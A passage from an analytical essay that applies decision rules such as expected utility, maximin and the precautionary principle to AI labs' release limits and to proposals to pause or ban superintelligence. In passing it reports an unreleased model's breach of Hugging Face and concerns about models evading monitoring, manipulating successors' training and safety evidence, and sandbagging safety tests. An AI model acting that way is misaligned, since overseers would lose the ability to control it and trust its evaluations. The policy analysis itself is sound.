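A running total avoids the forecast but, as with the farm chemicals, favours whoever applies first. Two releases at 0.4% bring the total to about 0.8%, so a third company with an equally risky model would have to wait, even if its model were the most useful of the three. Every company would therefore have a reason to release its model before finishing its safety work. Companies could instead trade shares of the budget, as factories do under some pollution caps, but the shares would then go to the models with the greatest commercial value, which may not be the ones that do the most good.

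Someone also has to enforce the budget on every developer. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a related reason for abandoning its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It argues that the total risk is what matters to society, and that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development.

With these invented numbers, Anthropic is right that one company cannot keep the total risk low. If one of twelve developers cut its risk to 0.05% per release and the other eleven stayed at 0.4%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from 61.8% to about 59%. But that reduction of nearly three percentage points is more than five times the risk that the original limit allowed for a single release. By that standard, one company's restraint helps a great deal, unless it also makes the other companies'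 models more dangerous, as Anthropic fears. Anthropic would prefer third parties to oversee all relevant developers, and such a body could administer a risk budget.

Regulators would have trouble measuring the risks. To be 95% confident that the average risk of catastrophe per release was below 0.4%, they would need about 750 releases without a catastrophe. For 0.05%, they would need about 6,000. Long before then, the models would have changed so much that the early releases would provide little evidence about the later ones.

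The estimates would therefore have to come from arguments about each model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes one form these could take, the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Without reliable estimates, a budget that allows a 0.05% risk per release is of little use, because the people enforcing it could not distinguish that risk from one ten times larger.

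### Judging a model by the risk it adds

Some rules are based on a model's *marginal risk*, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk in a baseline situation. The baseline often includes other companies' existing models.

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic may also argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

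Stefánsson's chain of small steps applies to such clauses, although he does not discuss them. Suppose the annual chance of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and an increase counts as meaningful if it is at least one percentage point. Five companies release models in turn, each adding 0.4 points, which brings the chance to 3%. Each company can say that it did not meaningfully increase the risk that existed before its release, but a single company proposing to raise the chance from 1% to 3% would have had to stop.

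If the benefits of each release at least make up for its 0.4-point increase, the five steps, transitivity and PP(δ) together produce the same contradiction as in the dam example. The government in that example had every height available and could compare the last with the first. The contradiction is easy to miss in practice because each company compares its model only with the situation just before its own release, and no one decides whether to accept the total increase.

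OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay better than the other developer's, which limits how far they can fall. If every company followed this rule, safeguards could fall towards those of the least careful developer, but not all the way. They would fall further only if a developer with no such rule released a model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI does not specify whether it would add up adjustments made in response to different competitors or judge each one separately. The safer interpretation is that it would add them up.

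A fixed baseline would prevent the slide more reliably, and both companies already use one to define some capabilities. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons with the help available from the tools of 2021. Anthropic judges help with new kinds of weapons against baselines such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the five-company example, a fixed baseline of 1% would stop the third release, which would bring the total increase to 1.2 points.

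Fixed baselines go out of date. By 2026 a mediocre model might offer far more help than anything available in 2021 but no more than a dozen models that anyone can already use, so refusing to release it would prevent very little. A company needs a current baseline to measure what its own decision would change, and a fixed one to measure how much danger has built up. Anthropic makes some use of both, since it promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. This promise makes the accumulated danger public but does not rule it out.

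One of Anthropic's reporting rules requires a new risk analysis when the company releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This handles small steps better than comparing each model with the previous upgrade, because a series of minor upgrades would eventually add up to a significant difference and trigger the rule.

Different baselines also make it hard to add up risks across the industry. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers' baselines vary and include human performance. If one company finds that its model is hardly more dangerous than a human expert, and another finds that its model is hardly more dangerous than last year's, nobody can add the two risks together.

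### Capabilities, interactions and unlisted dangers

The theorems apply to rules that compare acts by their likelihood of catastrophe, which a capability threshold does not do. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be safer than a weaker one with none. Refusing to release models above a certain capability does not commit a company to any limit on the likelihood of catastrophe, so Stefánsson's result does not show that the company's rule is inconsistent.

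This is only a limited defence. OpenAI says it chose its thresholds to mark "meaningful increases in risk of severe harm", which is partly a judgment about likelihood. Risk also accumulates across models even if no one has adopted a rule or the company has never estimated it. If models just below a capability threshold each have a 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, twenty of them have a 7.7% chance of causing at least one.

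The 7.7% depends on the risks being independent, and they may not be. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so a single flaw could affect every model. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance of a shared flaw that causes catastrophe, and a further 0.2% chance of catastrophe specific to each model. Each model still has a risk of about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in twenty releases falls to about 4.1%. If the only danger were a shared flaw with a 0.4% chance, the total would also be 0.4% and the conflict would disappear, but all twenty models could fail at once.

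Some models could make others more dangerous, whereas shared flaws only change the total risk. Such interactions violate the proviso in Sub-alternative Dominance that the parts of a plan must not affect one another. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, and so compromise its ability to control every other risk. Anthropic is concerned that models widely used inside AI companies could manipulate their successors' training, and even the evidence about whether those successors are safe. If that happened, a release that seemed to carry a 0.4% risk by itself could make the next one far more dangerous. The theorem does not apply to such a series of releases, but a company would have an even stronger reason to assess its models together.

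OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it can identify a causal path to severe harm and measure the relevant capability. It puts less developed concerns, such as models that deliberately do badly on safety tests, on a list for further research. A danger that nobody has thought of has no threshold, and the theorems don't cover it either, because PP(δ) and the threshold version both require a particular catastrophe to compare.

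Some precautions do not need a risk threshold. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. As in the Wingspread statement, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power it oversees, but a mistaken pause does fairly little harm, because the team can restart the run once it has found the cause of the alarm.

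## Arguments for pausing or banning advanced AI, read as decision rules

Limits on releases apply to one model at a time. Since 2023, campaigners and legislators have also proposed stopping work on whole classes of AI systems, including some that nobody has built yet. The proposals don't mention decision theory, but most state a condition for going ahead, and that condition shows roughly which decision rule the proposal needs.

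### Three proposals and what would end them

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this did not mean withdrawing existing systems. The letter said developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, and that this confidence should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects".

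Part of this follows from expected utility. Suppose that safe development is worth G, a catastrophe costs L, and not developing is worth 0. Development then has positive expected utility if the probability of catastrophe is below

G / (G + L).

With G = 1 and L = 99, the limit is 1%. If the catastrophe is about ten times worse (L = 999), the limit falls to 0.1%, so the developer needs more confidence. But if G and L both grow tenfold, the limit stays at 1%. The letter's wording requires more confidence in that case too, because the system's potential effects have grown. The letter's rule is therefore more cautious than expected utility about systems that could do both more good and more harm, unless the signatories meant only harmful effects.

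"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also called for shared safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a threshold version of the precautionary principle, but it doesn't give the threshold as a number. A footnote cites as precedent an international principle that AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a weaker standard. A 1% risk of disaster might be reasonable if the benefits were large enough, but it would still leave a reasonable doubt about safety.

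Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The consensus condition requires nearly every expert's probability, not just the average, to fall below a threshold. Suppose nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 5%. The average is 0.59%, so an official with a 1% limit would go ahead if she averaged the estimates, but not if she followed a strict consensus rule. The word "broad" presumably allows her to overrule one dissenter, though not three or four.

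Public buy-in is closer to the consent that Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar include in their argument scheme. The statement requires both conditions, so if scientists thought a 2% risk was unsafe, the public could not lift the prohibition even if it would gladly accept that risk in return for cures for most diseases.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that combines a pause with a ban. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had "established clear rules and model review processes". It would also permanently ban developing or deploying any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

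The sponsors call the ban permanent, and their summary gives no condition for lifting it. Unless Congress repealed the law, superintelligence would remain illegal even if researchers reduced the chance of catastrophe to one in a billion. The closest formal rule is strict caution, which rejects any option that carries a chance of catastrophe when a safe option exists. A supporter could also defend the ban by expected utility if she believed that no regulator could ever tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one.

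| | What ends the restriction | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Justified confidence, higher for larger effects | Threshold |
| 2025 statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Threshold for nearly every expert, plus consent |
| 2026 bill, pause | A regulator with rules in place | Depends on the rules |
| 2026 bill, ban | Nothing | Strict caution |

The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, quotes the bill's definition of a "precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. "Could lead to" sets no minimum likelihood, so alone it would be open to Manson's objection that almost anything might conceivably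 end in catastrophe. The list of six limits this problem, but the ban still depends on capability, and good safeguards would not make a system with a listed trait legal.

### Which arguments need a cautious rule

Some arguments for stopping would persuade almost anyone who accepted their factual premises. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill and was speaking for himself. He thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". If he is right, and stopping is much safer, then expected utility favours stopping as clearly as any precautionary rule does, so a critic would have to dispute his estimate.

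Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and that people should not take that gamble. He gives no probabilities, and his conclusion follows only under a cautious decision rule. Suppose success is worth 100, failure −100 and stopping 0. Maximin favours stopping, while maximax favours going ahead. If success and failure are equally likely, going ahead has an expected utility of 0, the same as stopping. With the same odds, under Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(p) = p², going ahead is worth −100 + 0.25 × 200 = −50, so stopping is better.

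Gardiner's restricted version of maximin might also support Cerón Uribe's position, but only if people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement supports this condition by separating superintelligence from AI tools, which it says "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". If tools can provide most of the benefits, people lose little by giving up superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank that opposes the bill, argues that people would lose more, because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Whether Gardiner's condition holds depends on how many of these benefits would require systems that the bill bans, which neither side has shown.

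One of the sponsors' arguments doesn't depend on a rule about risk. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. It describes the bill as holding them to those promises. This is a reasonable argument for a conditional pause, but it can't support a permanent ban, because none of the companies promised one.

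In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) writes that the world may need a pause, perhaps for several years, until people have much better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what they intend. He opposes a permanent ban adopted by only one country. Someone who maximizes expected utility could easily reach the same position, since waiting is worth more if people learn something in the meantime.

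### When pausing may also end in catastrophe

Stopping may not be the safe option, though it has been treated as one so far. In November 2026, Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic held that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. An unreleased OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face illustrates this. A full pause on training would avoid that danger at the companies that obeyed it, but less careful developers elsewhere might take the lead. Sanders and Casar try to reduce this risk by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls.

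Suppose proceeding has a 4% chance of ending in human extinction and pausing has a 3% chance. (These probabilities and the utilities below are invented.) If humanity survives, proceeding has a utility of 100 and pausing 60, because a pause delays the benefits. Extinction has a utility of −L. In one possible state only proceeding leads to extinction, in a second only pausing does, and in the third neither does.

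| Rule | Pausing has a 3% risk | Pausing has a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Tie | Tie |
| Leximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz | Proceed | Proceed |
| Threshold version with a 1% limit | No ranking | No ranking |
| PP(δ), if one point is sufficient | Pause | Proceed |
| Lexical rule | Pause | Proceed |
| Expected utility | Pause if L is above 3,780 | Proceed |
| Risk-weighted utility, r(p) = p² | Pause if L is above about 1,850 | Proceed |

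Maximin ranks the two options equally because the worst outcome of both is extinction. The rules most closely related to it all favour proceeding. Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes, which are 100 for proceeding and 60 for pausing. The Hurwicz criterion favours the option with the better best outcome, unless the weight on that outcome is zero. Under minimax regret, the largest regret from proceeding is L + 60, in the state where pausing would have saved humanity, and the largest regret from pausing is L + 100. So the old rules for choice without probabilities, which people often associate with caution, do not support a pause if the pause itself might end in extinction.

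The lexical rule does support pausing, but only while pausing has the smaller total probability of extinction. If that probability rises from 3% to 5%, the rule favours proceeding, even if proceeding has no benefits. Hardly anyone could claim to know these probabilities to within two points. A planner who thought 3% and 5% equally likely would average them to 4%, exactly matching the risk from proceeding, and would proceed because of the benefits. If she then came to think 3% very slightly more likely, no benefit could justify proceeding.

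Stewart uses the choice of whether to slow AI research as an example of uncertainty so severe that people may be unable to compare the likelihoods. On one view, slowing down helps prevent extinction, and on another, it delays large improvements in the lives of millions. If pausing carries a 3% risk on one reasonable model and a 5% risk on another, neither option is more dangerous on every model, and PP(δ) does not rank them.

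Expected utility also counts the benefits that a delay loses. At 3%, pausing is better if

0.97 × 60 − 0.03L > 0.96 × 100 − 0.04L,

which requires L to be above 3,780. Most people would probably put the badness of extinction far above 38 times the benefits of proceeding, in which case expected utility agrees with the lexical rule here. The rules differ more when the two risks are very close.

### Survival stories

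The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne propose one way to arrive at figures like 4% and 3% in their article on AI survival stories. They assume that AI will become extremely powerful and destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers may keep AI from becoming that powerful, or people may ban the research. If powerful AI arrives anyway, it may have goals that stop it from destroying humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable dangerous systems.

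Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each percentage below is the chance that a story comes true given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is the product of the chances of failure.

| | Proceed | Attempt a ban | Attempt a ban, with worse side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific barriers | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A successful ban | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Safe goals | 75% | 75% | 75% |
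| Detecting and disabling | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **4%** | **3%** | **5%** |

The calculation for the first column is 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the other two columns, the ban has an even chance of working, but if it fails, secret research makes dangerous systems harder to detect. The ban reduces the total risk as long as the chance of detecting and disabling such systems stays above 60%. Two people could agree about everything else in the table and still disagree about the ban because they estimate that chance differently.

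Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, calls the approach a refreshing new perspective. Most discussions assume that humanity will survive and then ask how likely various catastrophes are. Vredenburgh thinks that assuming destruction instead gives a better division of the ways humanity might be saved, and so better justified probabilities.

The result is a probability, which maximin cannot use, even though starting from destruction may sound like maximin. The lexical rule depends entirely on such a probability, so it would gain the most from a better method of estimating it. But dividing the problem into four parts doesn't make any part easier to measure, and the final probability is sensitive to each. For example, raising the chance of safe goals from 75% to 90% would reduce the risk of proceeding from 4% to 1.6%.

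### How long to wait

The choice between a pause and a permanent ban depends partly on how much each extra year of waiting reduces the risk. Suppose that going ahead today carries a 4% chance of extinction, that the first year of a pause lowers this by one percentage point, and that each later year lowers it by half as much as the year before. Suppose also that each year of waiting brings a 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes, such as a secret project, and that extinction is 400 times as bad as losing one year of AI's benefits.

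| Year of pause | Fall in risk from going ahead | Net fall, after the risk of waiting | Expected utility | Lexical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 0.9 points | Wait | Wait |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 0.4 points | Wait | Wait |
| 3 | 0.25 points | 0.15 points | Go ahead | Wait |
| 4 | 0.125 points | 0.025 points | Go ahead | Wait |
| 5 | 0.0625 points | −0.0375 points | Go ahead | Go ahead |

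Someone who maximizes expected utility waits two years, until the net fall is no longer above 0.25 points. Someone who follows the lexical rule waits four years, until another year would make extinction more likely overall. She ignores the lost benefits, however large. If waiting carried no risk, she would wait forever, because each year would make going ahead slightly safer. Under a lexical rule, a pause can therefore become a permanent ban without anyone deciding on one, unless waiting is dangerous or safety research stops producing results.

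This gives supporters of a pause a reason to state what would end it. The 2025 statement does, but it requires "broad scientific consensus", which may never arrive even if the risk becomes tiny. The pause in the 2026 bill ends once the regulator has its rules. That could be too early or too late, because the date depends on how quickly officials work.

### Welcoming tools and banning superintelligence

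Stefánsson used AI research as his example of a trade-off that most people accept, listing benefits such as less pollution and congestion, safer roads, and better diagnoses. Signatories of the 2025 statement can agree with him about these benefits and still oppose superintelligence. His weak trade-off condition requires only that *some* nonnegligible increase in danger be acceptable, so it doesn't commit them to accepting the much larger increase from superintelligence.

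They have a problem if tools become superintelligence through many small improvements, each with benefits that at least make up for its added risk. Anyone who accepts every step and also holds PP(δ) is in the same position as the government that kept raising its dam.

The ban on precursor traits would interrupt this sequence early. But as Reason points out, one listed trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the sponsors said that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. By their own account, the sequence has already passed the point where the bill would stop it.

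A better answer is that the steps are not all small. Once people can no longer shut a system down or correct it, the chance of catastrophe may jump, and the benefits of that step may not make up for it. The chain then breaks without violating transitivity. This fits the sponsors' stated aim of banning systems that humanity cannot fully control, and it would support such a ban better than a ban on systems that match human performance.

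### Is extinction a true either-or catastrophe?

The lexical model has trouble with harms that come in degrees, because one more patient in intensive care can make all economic benefits irrelevant. Extinction seems to avoid this problem best, because either some people remain or nobody does, so no official has to choose a cutoff. Stefánsson grants that for such outcomes "a miss is as good as a mile". Every other disaster also leaves survivors who might rebuild, compensate the victims or adopt a better policy, while extinction leaves nobody to enjoy the benefits that were supposed to justify the risk.

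The proposals address more harms than this argument does. The 2025 statement also lists economic obsolescence and losses of freedom, dignity and control, all of which come in degrees. The bill's definition of disempowerment includes "undermining the U.S. government", which can mean anything from a minor leak to a coup. Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding extinction still needs another reason to ban systems that could cause only these lesser harms.

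A referee for Stefánsson's paper questioned whether even extinction is binary. Perhaps extinction is bad because it reduces the number of people who will ever live, and that number is what matters. A catastrophe that leaves 10,000 survivors whose descendants die out after three centuries is better than one that kills everyone next year, but the difference looks like one of degree. Stefánsson accepts the binary view only for the sake of argument, and says the objection raises the question of whether any catastrophe is binary.

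Stating the lexical rule exactly makes the objection stronger. Humanity will presumably die out at some point whatever it does, so every option has an eventual extinction probability of 1. The options then tie on the first utility, and ordinary benefits decide everything, which the rule was meant to prevent. To avoid this, a defender has to add a date and minimize the chance of extinction before it. But this recreates the intensive-care problem, with days instead of patients, because if the date is a thousand years from now, extinction one day before it outweighs every ordinary good and extinction one day after it does not.

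A defender could choose a less arbitrary period, such as the lifetimes of people now alive, since a government can ask only them for consent. That would suit the 2025 statement's condition about public buy-in. But it would give no priority to preventing an extinction 150 years away, and many people think extinction is uniquely bad because it would deprive later generations of their lives.
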